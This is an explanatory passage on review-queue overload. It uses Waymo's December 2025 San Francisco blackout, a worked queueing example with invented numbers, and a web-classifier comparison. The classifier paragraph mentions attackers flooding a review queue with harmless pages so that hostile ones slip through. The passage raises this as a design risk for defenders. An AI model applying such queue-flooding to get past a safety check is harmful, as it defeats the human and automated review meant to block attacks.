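These calculations assume that flags arrive at a steady rate. That assumption failed on 20 December 2025 for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in San Francisco and has remote staff who respond to requests from its cars. That afternoon, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and put many traffic lights out of action.

Dark traffic lights were a familiar input for Waymo's cars. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat them as four-way stops but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these requests when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. In a larger one, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections in a day, but a sudden spike in requests caused a backlog that left some cars waiting and added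 to the traffic jams.

City officials' account is consistent with this explanation. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars had few problems early in the blackout, but by evening requests were increasingly overloading remote assistance. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

At a hearing in March 2026, officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, as Wang reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes this as more than 1,500 stalled taxis. It probably confused stops with cars, because the whole Bay Area fleet has just over 800, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*.

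People had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. SFCTA also reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Waymo's phone line for emergency services was overloaded too. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the city's dispatchers called it 31 times, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes for an answer.

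Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote operators it has per car, so this example of how such a backlog forms uses invented numbers. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every ten hours, and five operators can each handle one request a minute. The cars make 80 requests an hour and the operators can handle 300, so only about one request in 80 has to wait.

Now suppose a power cut makes every moving car ask for help every 15 minutes. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would make 3,200 requests an hour, more than ten times what the operators can handle. Waiting cars don't make new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing. By then, only about 75 cars are moving, and the other 725 each wait about 2.4 hours. Doubling the number of operators would get only about 75 more cars moving.

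A calculation based on average demand misses this because it assumes the cars' requests are independent. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that some taxis were also blocking others, so operators might have had to move particular cars first. That is difficult for a system that handles each car separately.

After the power cut, Waymo changed its software so that it can alert the whole fleet to a regional outage, and its cars can then cross dark intersections without asking for help. This removes many requests at once, but it also removes a human check that Waymo had previously thought these situations needed. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail in *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the federal government should require backup remote operations for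 catastrophic failures.

A web classifier can face the same problem. If a website software company changes its standard login page, thousands of harmless sites may become unfamiliar overnight. Reviewers can deal with them quickly if the system groups similar pages, so one decision covers them all. Otherwise, the developers need a rule for pages that arrive when the review queue is full. If the system accepts those pages, attackers have a reason to flood the queue with harmless unusual pages before sending the ones they want to get through. If it blocks them, a harmless software update can make thousands of sites unreachable.

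Some changes affect so many inputs that the operator has to stop the whole service. In November 2026, several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and caused more traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). An update about power cuts could not have helped them. Waymo paused its service that day, and the following week it stopped all service in the city before more storms arrived (Barmann, *Monday Morning Headlines*, 2026). Weather forecasts made the early stop possible, but the power cut had come without warning.
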